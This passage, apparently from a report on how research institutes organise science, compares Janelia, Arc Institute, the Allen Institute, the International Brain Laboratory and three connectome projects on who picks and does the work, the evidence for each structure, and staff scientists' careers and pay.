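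Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, which studies how the brain makes thought possible, became the first area in 2019. 4D Cellular Physiology, which studies how cells work together in organs and tissues, followed in 2022. Janelia's *About Us* still described the 15-year model in December 2025.

### What happened to the 15-year plan

Janelia abandoned the schedule in June 2026. McMurray (2026) reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that Janelia would close both programmes, seven years and four years after they began, and phase out work on rodents. Six to eight rodent labs have to wind down, roughly one in seven of the 49 labs that Janelia listed that month. Their leaders have about three years to finish and find new jobs, and each will receive an extra $1 million for the transition. Janelia offered some other labs the chance to adapt their research to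 the new plan.

The new plan centres on *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult and lacks the top part of its skull, so researchers can see the whole brain at work. According to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026), Janelia expects the number of scientists working on the fish to grow from about 10 to 100 or more. It will also triple its fish space to 6,000 square feet. A second project will develop AI tools to help scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the very large amounts of data the fish will produce.

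Rubin defended the closures by asking whether the work would happen if Janelia did not do it, a test he and O'Shea had used in 2019 to judge Janelia as a whole. He called the investigators in both programmes "first-rate" but said their work did not pass the test. Outside opinion on the new direction varied. Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, thought the fish was the right choice for studying how a brain produces behaviour. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington questioned spending so much on a niche subject of uncertain value while other neuroscientists were short of money.

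Two of the scientists who have to leave told McMurray that they felt betrayed. A group leader in the cognitive neuroscience programme said that four or five years was enough time to set up experiments but not to turn them into papers that other employers would understand. Janelia had also barred its group leaders from outside grants, so they will compete for university jobs without the early-career funding that other candidates may have. Both scientists spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, and their views may not be typical.

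Their complaint still points to a real weakness in Janelia's structure. Internal funding freed group leaders from grant committees, but it also let one employer close several labs at once. The fifteen-year research areas were supposed to make up for this by giving people long notice of a change. Janelia has to find new work for anyone it keeps, but it doesn't have to keep a group leader whose subject it has dropped.

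The fish project is also closer to the Allen Institute's way of working than anything Janelia planned in 2006. Janelia's *Our Model* promises "free-flowing and self-assembling collaborative teams" and contrasts them with top-down projects. Moving a hundred people to work on one animal takes a decision by the institute's leaders, even if groups organise themselves within the programme. How much the project resembles a pipeline will depend on whether group leaders or staff teams do most of the work, which will become clear as Janelia hires.

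### Arc's investigators

Arc's founders had worked on Fast Grants, a programme that gave scientists money quickly during the Covid pandemic. Their thinking about Arc started from a survey in which nearly 80% of the programme's recipients said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend all their existing funding freely. The founders concluded that grants for specific projects were preventing scientists from working on their best ideas.

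Arc pays its Core Investigators, its name for PIs, for renewable eight-year terms. According to Arc Institute's *Arc Core Investigators*, they have a guaranteed annual budget and typically run labs of 8 to 20 people. They choose their own questions, and in *The Arc Model*, Arc Institute promises them "complete autonomy" regardless of short-term risk.

Arc's labs are much more like university labs than Janelia's are. Core Investigators can hold faculty posts at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco, and PhD students from those universities can do their research at Arc. An investigator who also has tenure at a partner university would still have a job if Arc did not renew their term, a protection that Janelia's group leaders lack.

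The largest Arc labs are as big as the groups that Rubin thought would stop people from talking to other labs. Arc tries to encourage collaboration in other ways, including an open-plan building that houses all the Core Investigators' labs. It also has professional teams that work with many labs at once. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly, and Arc is too new for its results to show which works better. It planned its first open call for Core Investigators for 2022, so the first eight-year terms from that call will end in about 2030.

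### The Technology Centers

When Arc Institute launched in 2021, it argued that academic science rewards novelty more than robustness, which makes it difficult to build a long career on comparing and improving tools. Many researchers leave for industry after their training, and labs lose their expertise. Arc proposed to keep such people in its Technology Centers by offering competitive pay and putting them in teams like those at a biotechnology company.

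There are five centres, each with its own speciality.

| Technology Center | What its staff do |
|---|---|
| Genome engineering | Improve gene-editing tools and run large screens, which change many genes and record the effects |
| Multi-omics | Measure many molecules in cells, such as RNA and proteins |
| Cellular models | Grow human cells into organoids and other models of human tissue |
| Mammalian models | Develop animals that reproduce features of human disease |
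| Computation | Write software, analyse data and develop machine-learning methods |

Arc's founders expected the staff to invent and compare technologies as well as provide a service, and they saw questions from the Core Labs as a key source of ideas. Arc also has shared facilities, whose job is to provide a service.

The centres' leaders have experience suited to this role. Alexander Dobin, who directs the bioinformatics group, developed STAR, a widely used program that matches RNA fragments to the genome. Several others came from drug or biotechnology companies. Thomas Sandmann, who leads the computational biology group, previously worked at Genentech and Denali Therapeutics.

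### From serving labs to running initiatives

Arc has since given the centres larger projects of their own. It earlier described them as developing important technologies and distributing them "within the institute". Arc Institute's *Arc Technology Centers* now calls them "the driving force" behind two institute-wide initiatives, to build a virtual cell and to develop treatments for Alzheimer's disease. Arc Institute's *A new approach to scientific collaboration* says Arc has more than 300 scientists and divides its research into curiosity-driven work by investigators and collaborative work on these initiatives.

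Arc Institute's job advert *Senior Director, Cellular Models Technology Center* describes a centre of about 15 full-time staff, all paid from internal funds. Its stem-cell group already has four people and a leader. The director must lead all the cell-modelling work for the Alzheimer's initiative and coordinate it with the teams that edit genes, run screens, measure molecules and analyse data. The director must also work with Core Investigators and other centres on different diseases.

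Those duties can conflict. If an investigator needs a new kind of nerve cell in the same month that the initiative needs a thousand dishes of an existing one, the director has to decide who waits. Staff on the genomics platform, which sequences DNA and RNA for both the initiatives and the investigators' labs, have to make similar choices. The Allen Institute's engineering group has the same problem because it serves every division. Arc's investigators control their own labs' budgets and research questions, but not the staff whose help they may need.

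### Who does what in the Virtual Cell Initiative

The institute, rather than any single investigator, sets the goal of Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative. Arc wants a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a change in one of its genes. Scientists could then look for changes that would make a diseased cell healthy, and test the most promising ones in the laboratory. This work would be too big for one 20-person lab, even if its members did nothing else.

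Staff produce the initiative's single-cell screening data, for example. They use gene-editing tools to change one gene in each of many thousands of cells, then sequence each cell's RNA to see which genes are active. They also read a genetic label that identifies the changed gene. Comparing these cells with unaltered ones shows what each change did. Staff have to repeat the screen in different types of cell because changing a gene may have a strong effect in a nerve cell and none in an immune cell.

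Groups in the Technology Centers make these data. Dara Leto's group generates single-cell datasets from different kinds of cell. Paul Datlinger's group develops new screening methods, especially for engineering T cells, a type of immune cell. Before he joined Arc, Datlinger invented CROP-seq, a technique for identifying the gene that a screen has changed in each cell.

The centres also employ machine-learning researchers, who work alongside the experimental biologists. A model learns from pairs of gene changes and cell responses, then has to predict responses that were not in its training data. If each lab had run its screen differently, the model could learn differences in handling as if they were differences in biology. The Allen Institute standardised its brain recordings for the same reason.

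Arc has therefore assigned a goal to staff teams, much as the Allen Institute did with its brain atlases, while leaving its investigators free to ignore it. This protects the labs from having to join a project they did not choose. It also makes the initiative depend on the scientific judgement of the institute's leaders, because an investigator who doubts the goal can work on something else. Arc's founders hoped that labs and centres would exchange ideas constantly, but Arc's descriptions of itself are partly recruitment material and do not show how often they do.

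### The three institutes compared

Some of Janelia's group leaders are looking for universities to take their labs, while Jeff Carroll has joined the Allen Institute because his university lab was too small. Carroll studies Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, and carries the gene for it. He thought the obvious treatment was to get rid of the faulty gene, but his lab had too few people to develop such a treatment. He told KNKX (*We finally know enough about how the brain breaks*, 2026) that research on the necessary scale is difficult with "five or six or even 10 people". He joined the institute's $400 million Brain Health accelerator, which has made Huntington's one of its first targets.

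Carroll already knew what he wanted to do but lacked the means, so a large team suited him. Janelia designed its labs for scientists who have an unusual idea and need several years to find out whether it works. Arc tries to accommodate both kinds of scientist in one building, and the Allen Institute and Janelia have each moved partway towards this.

| | Allen Institute | Janelia | Arc Institute |
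|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | Leaders set goals for each division; investigators work within them, and outside scientists can propose experiments | Group leaders choose for their labs, within areas that Janelia's leaders select; steering committees help to direct project teams | Core Investigators choose for their labs; the institute sets the goals of the two initiatives |
| Who does the work | Mainly staff teams, along with investigators' groups | Postdocs, staff and a few students in small labs; staff in project teams and support teams | Labs of 8 to 20 people, including students; professional staff in five Technology Centers |
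| How long people stay | Divisions last about 15 years, and staff can move to new work | Group leaders have up to 10 years, with a review at five; staff can stay longer, but nobody has tenure | Core Investigators have eight-year renewable terms; Technology Centers offer long-term jobs |
| What counts as success | Standard datasets that other scientists use, and discoveries | Work that would not happen elsewhere, and tools that other labs adopt | Discoveries by the labs, better technologies, and progress on the virtual cell and Alzheimer's disease |
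| Who can stop a project | The institute's leaders, who can close a division | Group leaders within their labs; Janelia's leaders, who can close a whole research area | Core Investigators within their labs; the institute's leaders for the initiatives |

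## What does the evidence say each structure does well?

The Allen Institute, Janelia and Arc study different subjects with different amounts of money, so their records alone cannot show which structure works better. Stronger evidence comes from cases where differently organised groups made the same kind of product. Neuroscience has two large-scale examples, recordings of activity in the mouse brain and maps of the connections between neurons.

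### Twenty-one labs running one experiment

The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) is a network of about 20 labs, mostly at universities, that agreed to run the same experiment and pool the results. Three neuroscientists who joined it, Zachary Mainen, Michael Häusser and Alexandre Pouget, had argued for this kind of collaboration in a commentary in Nature. According to the Simons Foundation's *Neuroscience in a Global Era*, they wanted labs to choose a single behaviour, aim for a goal they could reach within about ten years, and organise themselves without direction from above.

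The IBL started in 2017 with 21 groups in five countries and £10 million from two charities, the Simons Foundation and Wellcome. Wellcome's *Virtual brain lab brings together leading neuroscientists across the world* says half the groups would do experiments and half would develop theories and tools for analysing the data.

The founders of the International Brain Laboratory (IBL) borrowed from the ATLAS collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. ATLAS has thousands of scientists around the world who work without a central chain of command. The founders saw the Allen Institute as the alternative. In the Simons Foundation's *Building a New Model for Neuroscience Research*, Matteo Carandini of University College London describes the IBL as a middle way between top-down projects and individual labs. He considers individual labs creative but disorganised and prone to duplicating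 each other's work.

Members decide by consent. A proposal goes ahead unless someone objects, and members may object only if they think it could harm the collaboration. Working groups handle particular problems, and staff and postdocs have representatives at leadership meetings.

Under this arrangement, staff caught some problems that investigators had overlooked. Häusser recalls that the PIs did not treat faulty camera timing as a priority until Olivier Winter, a programmer from the oil industry, warned that it was corrupting the data. A technician, Ines Laranjeira, noticed that labs were feeding their mice different diets. The mice's behaviour became more consistent once every lab used the same food, although the labs changed several other things at the same time. Anne Churchland, a founding member, thinks the system still lets a few loud people drown out others.

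### What agreement cost

The theorists and experimenters argued heatedly over which experiment to run. The theorists wanted a complicated task that would give them rich data, and the experimenters wanted one that a dozen labs could teach to mice. They settled on a task in which a striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre. The pattern is sometimes faint or missing and appears more often on one side for a while, so the mouse does better if it also uses recent experience.

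The first labs to try the task got very different results. A working group listed about 50 possible causes, including temperature, humidity and the protein in the mice's food, and spent six months standardizing them across the labs. The labs' results then became so similar that an algorithm could not identify which lab had trained a mouse. By contrast, the Allen Institute's managers never had to persuade the heads of independent labs to follow a procedure.

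The labs then recorded from the brains of trained mice with Neuropixels probes, which the Allen Brain Observatory also uses. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes 699 probe insertions by 12 labs in 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. Only 75,708 of the 621,733 recorded units, about one in eight, passed strict tests for a signal from a single neuron.

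| | Allen Brain Observatory | International Brain Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 100 in 2016, at one institute | About 50 researchers in 2020, across some 20 labs |
| Who decides | The institute's leaders | Members, by consent |
| What the mice do | In the first survey, watch images with no task | Make decisions for a reward |
| Timing | Plan in 2014, first data in 2016, main survey paper in 2020 | Launch in 2017, paper on behaviour in 2021, brain-wide map in 2025 |
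| Size of the product | Imaging of over 63,000 neurons in six areas, and probe recordings of over 40,000 units in more than 14 regions | 621,733 units in 279 areas, including 75,708 well-isolated neurons |
| Who analysed the data | Institute staff, then outside scientists | Experimenters and theorists in the member labs, then outside scientists |

The Observatory released data sooner after its launch, but the IBL attempted something harder, because its labs had to train every mouse before recording and covered a whole side of the brain. The number of units also depends on how strictly each project filters its recordings, so we can't tell from the totals which group worked more efficiently. The IBL probably cost more than the £10 million, because its member labs already had buildings, equipment and salaried leaders.

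The map shows an advantage of large surveys, whoever runs them. Most labs use earlier findings to choose which brain regions to record from. Meshulam and colleagues point out that this can lead labs to regions that seem essential to a decision, yet experimenters can sometimes switch those regions off with little effect on behaviour. The IBL recorded almost everywhere and found activity linked to the mouse's coming movement in nearly the whole brain, while signals about the image appeared in fewer regions. A lab that studied only one region could not have found this.

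### Can separate labs match a single institute?

The Allen Institute had shown that standard procedures make recordings more consistent within one facility. In The Transmitter's *Reproducibility is a team sport*, Churchland explains that it was still unclear whether they would do the same across separate labs. The IBL was well placed to test this because every lab aimed a probe at the same spot in every mouse.

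Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, compared 121 of these repeated recordings from ten labs with the Allen Institute's probe recordings and a dataset from Nick Steinmetz and colleagues. They ran all three datasets through the same software and quality checks, then counted the neurons each probe detected per recording site. The number depended strongly on the brain region but did not differ significantly between the datasets (p = 0.31).

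The team also took 100 recordings from the three datasets, hid where they came from, and asked three people to rate their quality from 1 to 10. The ratings did not differ systematically between datasets.

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two structures. It suggests that a network of labs can make recordings as good as those of a specialised institute, though it could have missed a small difference in quality. It also doesn't measure how much work each group needed to reach that quality. Most of its authors belong to the IBL, but the raters didn't know where the recordings came from, which reduces the risk of bias.

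On average, the IBL labs' probes entered the brain about 0.36 millimetres from the planned point, and no lab was systematically worse than the others. Experimenters had deliberately moved some probes slightly to avoid blood vessels, but this explained only part of the error. Churchland also blames differences in brain size, but Banga and colleagues found no link between the error and a mouse's weight or brain volume. They suspect that landmarks on the skull are an unreliable guide to the brain underneath.

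After the quality checks, the labs matched on basic measures such as how often neurons fired, but they sometimes disagreed on the share of neurons in a region that responded to the image or the mouse's choice. A lab usually records too few neurons to estimate that share well. Analyses that used many neurons together were more stable.

These results also bear on ordinary investigator-led labs, which collect most of the data in neuroscience. Banga and colleagues argue that labs using their own procedures should be expected to agree no more closely than labs with carefully matched procedures. On this evidence, a single small lab can produce sound data, but other labs may not be able to reproduce its finer conclusions about individual neurons.

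### The network needed staff too

The IBL's independent labs relied on professional staff, so the project does not show that such labs can do this work without them. It began with three research software engineers and has since tripled that number, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Science of Team Science*. Hannah Bayer, the IBL's former executive director, says neuroscientists usually write their own scripts, which doesn't work when ten or eleven labs are collecting data together. The engineers built software that people with different levels of experience could all use.

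They also dealt with errors that a small lab might never notice. The IBL runs dozens of automatic checks on its data, but they missed a fault that deleted a few milliseconds from every second of recording. Someone found it by looking at the data. Some widely used programs also failed on a portion of the recordings, which staff saw only when they ran the programs on a very large number of files. A lab with 20 recordings might have had no failures, or fixed one by hand.

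*20 Lessons in Team Science*, the IBL's account of its own experience, lists professional core staff and shared governance as the collaboration's two main strategies. The IBL therefore has a mixed structure, like Janelia's and Arc's, but its labs belong to many employers and its core staff serve the collaboration.

The staff look likely to outlast the original project. After the brain-wide map, the IBL moved on to smaller projects led by individual investigators, which used the same software and databases. Building these tools required a shared goal, but labs with separate goals can use them. The IBL is now turning its engineers into a central team, IBL Core, that helps other neuroscience labs. The team says the smaller projects taught it to support many different ways of working.

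### Three maps of the brain's wiring

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers cut or mill brain tissue into extremely thin layers, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and use software to trace every neuron through the stack of images. The software makes mistakes, such as joining two neurons together or breaking one in half, so people have to correct its work. This correction is called proofreading, and it takes years of labour.

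Three large projects have organised that labour differently. Janelia's FlyEM project team worked with Google and several universities to map the "hemibrain", a large part of the centre of one fruit fly's brain. Princeton University leads FlyWire, which mapped a whole fly brain with help from many labs and outside proofreaders. MICrONS mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex by passing the work between Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton.

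| | Hemibrain | FlyWire | MICrONS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Size of the product | About 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses (connections) | 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses | More than 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses, plus recordings of about 75,000 neurons |
| Who did the work | Janelia staff and partners | Many labs, then central teams, with companies and volunteers | Teams at three institutions, each responsible for a stage |
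| Time and labour | Over 50 person-years of proofreading in about two years | About 33 person-years of proofreading | Six months of imaging; proofreading of a subset of neurons is still under way |
| Who analysed it | Janelia and partner labs, then anyone | Labs in the consortium, then anyone | The project's teams, then anyone |

FlyWire seems to have been much more efficient than the hemibrain, needing about three person-months of proofreading per thousand neurons, compared with about two person-years. It was also about as complete where the two can be compared. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that when 826 FlyWire neurons were proofread again, the second round agreed with the first on 99.2% of their volume, by a standard accuracy score.

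Most of this difference may be unrelated to how the teams were organised. More than half of FlyWire's neurons lie in the brain's visual areas, where neurons are on average only a third as long as in the central brain and so probably quicker to correct. FlyWire also came later and used different images and software. The figures are the projects' own estimates, and they cover proofreading but not building the software or taking the images.

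Where the two maps overlap, the number of cells of each type and the strong connections are largely the same, even though the maps come from different flies. Both structures can therefore make a reliable connectome. FlyWire's researchers also benefited from the hemibrain's published data, using its list of cell types as a starting point for their own.

### Why labs alone leave gaps

The clearest lesson from the connectomes is that groups pursuing their own questions can leave gaps in coverage. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) explains that when many earlier groups traced particular circuits in the same images, some regions were mapped well and others were missing. It compares this with early genetics, when groups studied their favourite genes before anyone had a whole genome to search.

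The hemibrain team instead worked through the entire volume. Researchers can now use a public database to find out in seconds which neurons connect to a given cell, while earlier methods often took months. The team traced both ends of more than 80% of the connections in some regions but under 20% in others. Still, staff working from a common plan had no reason to skip a region just because nobody in their lab studied it.

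FlyWire used both approaches. Labs across the consortium did much of the early proofreading, concentrating on the neurons they cared about. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. The author list also includes people at SixEleven in the Philippines, which provides dedicated proofreading teams.

The labs could not finish the job alone, but they were essential for naming neurons in regions that the hemibrain had barely covered, which required people who knew those regions well. A proofreader can learn to spot where software has broken a neuron without knowing what the neuron does, but working out its type is a scientific question. FlyWire therefore gave the repetitive work to staff and the specialist work to investigators.

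Later fly projects have used similar methods. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a map proofread by academic scientists, volunteers and dedicated teams at Princeton and two outside organisations. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 expert proofreaders spent about 44 person-years over three years on a map of the male fly's nervous system.

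### Passing one mouse between three institutions

The MICrONS project needed skills that no single group had, so three institutions divided the work. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) explain in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* that scientists at Baylor filmed the activity of a mouse's neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where staff prepared the brain tissue and cut it into almost 28,000 slices. Researchers at Princeton aligned the images of the slices and traced the cells.

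The cutting took 12 days. The machine ran automatically, but people watched it in shifts around the clock so that they could stop it if several slices in a row were at risk. Five microscopes then ran for about six months to image the slices. All the neural recordings came from that one animal, so a serious mistake at the Allen Institute could have wasted the work at Baylor.

Work like this suits an institute with long-term technical staff. It needs people who will work night shifts for someone else's experiment, and it doesn't divide neatly into individual research projects. But choosing what the mouse should see and interpreting its neurons' responses required vision specialists. The three institutions could work separately because each stage produced something they could hand over, first a mouse with a set of recordings and then a set of images.

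The dataset has nearly ten times as many synapses as FlyWire's, but it is less finished. People have corrected only some of its neurons so far and chose to release the rest with the software's errors, so the project can't be ranked against the fly maps by cost per neuron. The project's tools did help FlyWire, whose proofreaders used a system that came out of the same effort to scale up the work.

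### What small labs do well

Evidence for the strengths of small labs is thinner, partly because their successes are scattered across thousands of papers. One example of those strengths comes from Janelia, where the calcium sensor that the GENIE team improved started in Loren Looger's lab. The connectome projects also relied on methods that small groups had developed earlier.

Many neuroscientists believe this is the usual pattern. In 2016 Adrienne Fairhall of the University of Washington told the journal Neuron that a smaller group may be the better place to work out and test an initial idea, while large teams are better at improving new technology, spreading it and standardising procedures. Richard Tsien of New York University preferred what he called "medium science", in which labs do their own small projects but meet weekly to discuss unfinished work. These are the opinions of two experienced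 scientists who led academic labs.

The IBL's experience partly supports Fairhall. Its members agreed on a modified version of a task neuroscientists already used, and they spent months making it reliable. A large group has good reason to choose a familiar task, because every lab has to be able to do it, while an investigator with three people can try an unusual one and drop it in a month.

### The missing experiment

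All these comparisons have the same weakness, because nobody has randomly assigned projects to staff teams or groups of investigator-led labs. The IBL and the Allen Institute chose different experiments, and the two fly maps used different flies, microscopes and software. The people who chose each structure probably also chose projects that suited it.

Researchers have looked for broader patterns across many scientists. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied large and small teams, and Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied how hierarchy within teams affects their work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) examined long-term funding of investigators, and Conti and Liu (2015) examined the make-up of labs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. None of these studies tested the same project under two randomly assigned structures.

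Without random assignment, it is hard to tell what caused a difference. Large teams tend to form around projects that need large teams, so their papers may differ from small teams' papers for that reason alone. Funders give long-term money to people they expect to succeed. A lab that is already doing well can attract better postdocs, so its results may affect its staffing rather than the other way around. Statistical adjustments help with differences that researchers can measure, but ambition and the quality of an idea are hard to measure.

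Researchers also disagree about how to measure success. Some studies of teams use the disruption index, which scores a paper by whether later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, but it is disputed how well the index captures new ideas. Citation counts have drawn similar doubts. The NIH has funded large team projects through its BRAIN Initiative, and *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* credits the projects' shared cores with supporting staff scientists. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Experiment in Team Research* covers the same programme. One reviewer questioned whether its citation measure showed that the projects had succeeded, while another thought it documented well that many teams had won further funding and published influential papers.

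Citations are an especially poor measure of the products compared here. A researcher may use a connectome every week for a year and cite it once. The number of users, or of questions that a dataset made it possible to answer, would better reflect a staff team's goal, but few projects collect these figures in a comparable way.

A randomised trial of whole institutes is unrealistic, but a funder could learn a good deal from a smaller study. In 2016, Sundquist and Matthews suggested studying existing differences in how labs are staffed and funded. The NIH's in-house labs rely more on permanent staff than most university labs do, and the National Cancer Institute had begun to fund some staff scientists directly. They wanted researchers to compare productivity as well as cost.

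Direct funding would allow a fair test. If more labs applied for a staff scientist than a funder could afford, it could choose among the good applicants by lottery, then compare the labs that won with those that lost. This would show what a staff scientist adds to an investigator's lab, but not whether a staff team should replace the lab. To test that, a funder could ask a staff team and an investigator-led lab to produce the same dataset, with the same budget and quality checks. Such a comparison is technically possible, since Banga and colleagues judged three datasets by one standard in their work on the IBL's repeated recordings.

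## What careers do staff scientists and engineers have, and do they stay?

A staff team can build experience only if its members stay for several years. University scientists usually advance by becoming professors and running labs, which many staff scientists don't want to do. The Allen Institute, Janelia and Arc offer them other ways to advance, and job titles and adverts give a fair idea of how senior they can become.

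### Grades and pay at the Allen Institute

The Allen Institute's staff directory for June 2026 lists separate grades for different kinds of work. Research associates, who generally do not list a doctorate, rise from grade I to grade III and then to Senior. Scientists, who have PhDs, rise through the same four grades, and software engineers also have numbered grades. Investigators, who often lead teams, can be Assistant, Associate or full.

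Some staff can advance without managing anyone. The directory lists senior research associates separately from senior research associate supervisors, and software engineers separately from software managers.

Job adverts, most from 2026, list the pay for many of these grades, including the Allen Institute's *Research Associate III*, *Scientist I* and *Scientist III*.

| Grade | Advertised salary |
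|---|---|
| Research Associate I | $54,250–66,450 |
| Research Associate III | $76,000–93,150 |
| Senior Research Associate | $92,250–114,100 |
| Scientist I | $86,150–106,650 |
| Scientist II | $105,600–130,650 |
| Scientist III | $128,050–160,050 |
| Investigator | $224,200–294,250 |

A senior research associate can earn more than a new scientist with a PhD, so the institute rewards experience at the bench. The salary range for each scientist grade starts roughly where the one below it ends, but the lowest salary for a full investigator is 40% above the highest for a Scientist III.

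The grades in between may not close much of that gap. Ellis, a website of salaries by job title, lists about $140,000 for a senior scientist at the institute and $151,950 for an assistant investigator, both within the range for a Scientist III. These figures are rough because each comes from only two records. A staff scientist who wants to earn much more probably has to become a full investigator, unless they work in machine learning, where the Allen Institute offered $206,500 to $298,000 for an *AI Research Scientist, Senior*.

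### Long careers without permanent jobs at Janelia

Janelia offers long-term careers to researchers who do not lead groups, but nobody there has a permanent post. Rubin and O'Shea reported in 2019 that three-quarters of its researchers on six-figure salaries were not group leaders. If all 41 group leaders earned that much, so did about 120 other researchers, roughly a third of Janelia's 350 or so scientists at the time.

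The lower grades pay much less. In 2025 HHMI advertised a research specialist job in a Janelia lab at $70,290 to $114,180, and said that new recruits typically earn no more than the midpoint, $87,800. A Janelia postdoc earns $74,200, according to another HHMI advert, so the two jobs pay about the same at first. But Janelia appoints postdocs for one year at a time and for at most five years in total, while a research specialist can stay longer and earn more.

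Promotion at Janelia often brings responsibility for other people's work. According to a job advert, an Associate Project Scientist on a project team could become a full Project Scientist, who supervises the team's researchers. HHMI's Manager of Molecular Genomics and Flow Cytometry runs a shared facility and earns $105,779 to $171,891. HHMI also asks for experience of managing projects or programmes at the top of its three AI Scientist grades.

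### Arc's attempt to compete with industry

Arc Institute said in its plan for the Technology Centers that it would pay research scientists and programmers competitively with biotechnology and technology companies. Arc Institute's *Scientist, Genome Editing Technologies, Hsu Lab* (2026) lists a salary of $121,250 to $159,500 for a staff post in an investigator's lab. In late 2025, Arc Institute advertised for a senior scientist in bioinformatics at $152,500 to $190,000, plus a possible bonus.

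These salaries are well above what most universities pay. When ASCB polled staff scientists and employers at its 2023 panel, most reported salaries of $80,000 to $100,000. Arc's range for the Hsu Lab post is 50 to 60% higher, though some of the difference probably reflects three years of inflation and the cost of living around Palo Alto. Arc's pay is harder to compare with industry's, because base salaries leave out the shares that many companies give their staff.

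Arc Institute is a non-profit and has no shares to give, so it rewards staff for staying through a Compound Cash Grant Program, which pays a fixed sum in half-yearly instalments over several years. It has offered these grants to a machine-learning team leader, on top of a salary of $380,000 to $420,000, and Arc Institute's *Scientific Program Manager Lead* also includes them. Anyone who resigns presumably gives up the remaining payments, as an employee leaving a technology company gives up unvested shares.

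The highest jobs in Arc Institute's Technology Centers seem to involve management. Arc lists 11 leaders there (eight associate directors, two directors and a senior director), and each runs a group or a whole centre. Nine had worked in industry, so Arc has been able to attract people from companies into these jobs. The list covers only leaders, so Arc may also have senior specialists who manage nobody.

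Many technology companies deliberately created senior jobs for technical staff who don't manage people. Thompson and Chapin describe how these "individual contributors" gain influence while still doing mostly technical work. One might guide a team's technical decisions, design an important new system or handle an emergency. A research institute could create a similar job for a scientist who is the best at a difficult measurement but would be a poor manager.

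Not every staff job at Arc Institute is long-term; one example is *Senior Research Associate, HPC Production (Fixed-Term Contract)* (2026).

### University staff and the next grant

Most staff scientists at American universities depend on funding from their group leader or institution. Many universities have a career ladder for them that rewards independence with higher titles, such as research assistant professor. Emory University's medical school created a staff scientist career path in 2016, with promotion levels similar to those for faculty, and 138 people were on it by 2021 (Newman, Gulliver and Leggett, 2022, *Quantifying and describing the experiences of long-term researchers (LTRs) at Imperial*).

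A career ladder does not help much if funding for the job runs out. Staff scientists can often apply for their own grants, but ASCB's panel warned that they may be less competitive than applicants with titles such as group leader. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, addresses this with its R50 award, which pays for research specialists who do not want to become independent investigators. It covers people in clinical research, labs or shared facilities, including data scientists in the last two. The NCI set it up about eight years before the 2023 panel and allows renewals. A specialist with an R50 relies less on the PI's next grant, but the panel found very few other awards of this kind.

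Thompson and Chapin propose instead that an early-career PI and an experienced research scientist run a lab together, with a federal agency paying for salaries and equipment for five to seven years. They cite the AbuGoot Lab at MIT and the Carpenter-Singh Lab at the Broad Institute as labs that already have two leaders. Co-leading a lab would give a career scientist more status but would not suit someone who wants to avoid management altogether.

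British universities have similar problems. Vitae, an organisation that supports researchers' careers, surveyed 13,334 staff and research students at 53 institutions for its 2025 Culture, Employment and Development of Academic Researchers Survey (CEDARS). Among staff who do only research, 64% were on fixed-term contracts and 13% on contracts that last only as long as their funding, according to Vitae's *Strengthening the UK Higher Education Research Workforce*. Only 45% of these researchers thought the route to promotion was clear, compared with 36% of technical staff and 63% of staff who both teach and do research.

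In the same survey, 94% of staff who teach and do research had permanent contracts, but only 46% agreed that their future was secure. Vitae links this insecurity to financial pressure and restructuring across the sector.

### Long service at Imperial College

Newman and colleagues studied what happens to people who stay in university research posts for many years. They obtained personnel figures from Imperial College London, surveyed 212 long-term researchers and 92 PIs, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Of the 1,720 people in Imperial's research grades, 370 had been there for at least five years and 73 for at least 14.

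Many of the long-serving researchers did far more than a typical postdoc. Among those with eight to ten years' experience, 76% supervised students, half taught, and 57% managed a lab or people. Most could not rise above the research associate grade, so their pay did not keep up with their responsibilities. Some moved to contracts for technical and professional staff, but often found that colleagues then stopped treating them as scientists. One supervised three PhD students but could not be the main supervisor of any of them.

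Promotion could even lead to someone losing their job. One PI described a researcher who was promoted while working on a fixed grant. The higher salary used up the grant faster, which shortened the contract, and the researcher left for a job outside universities. A similar problem could arise on any career ladder that relies on fixed grants, because raises have to come out of the same budget.

Researchers also depended heavily on their PI. Some avoided conflict with the PI, or did not ask about their own contracts, because they feared harming their careers. A few who had worked for the same PI for decades faced losing their jobs when that PI retired, the same risk Posadas described in Demkov's lab in Texas.

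Universities have some choice over which contracts they give researchers. The University of Bristol's guidance is to give an open-ended contract if funding should last at least 12 months, while Imperial usually starts with a fixed term. British universities have to consider people for an open-ended contract after four years of continuous employment. Bristol's approach gives researchers more recognition and somewhat better protection, but an open-ended contract doesn't guarantee a salary because its funding can still run out.

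### Do staff stay?

None of the three institutes appears to publish a turnover rate for its staff. Arc Institute tells applicants that it expects the best people to build long careers there, and the Allen Institute welcomes them "whether you stay for two years or 20". These recruitment messages don't show how many people leave.

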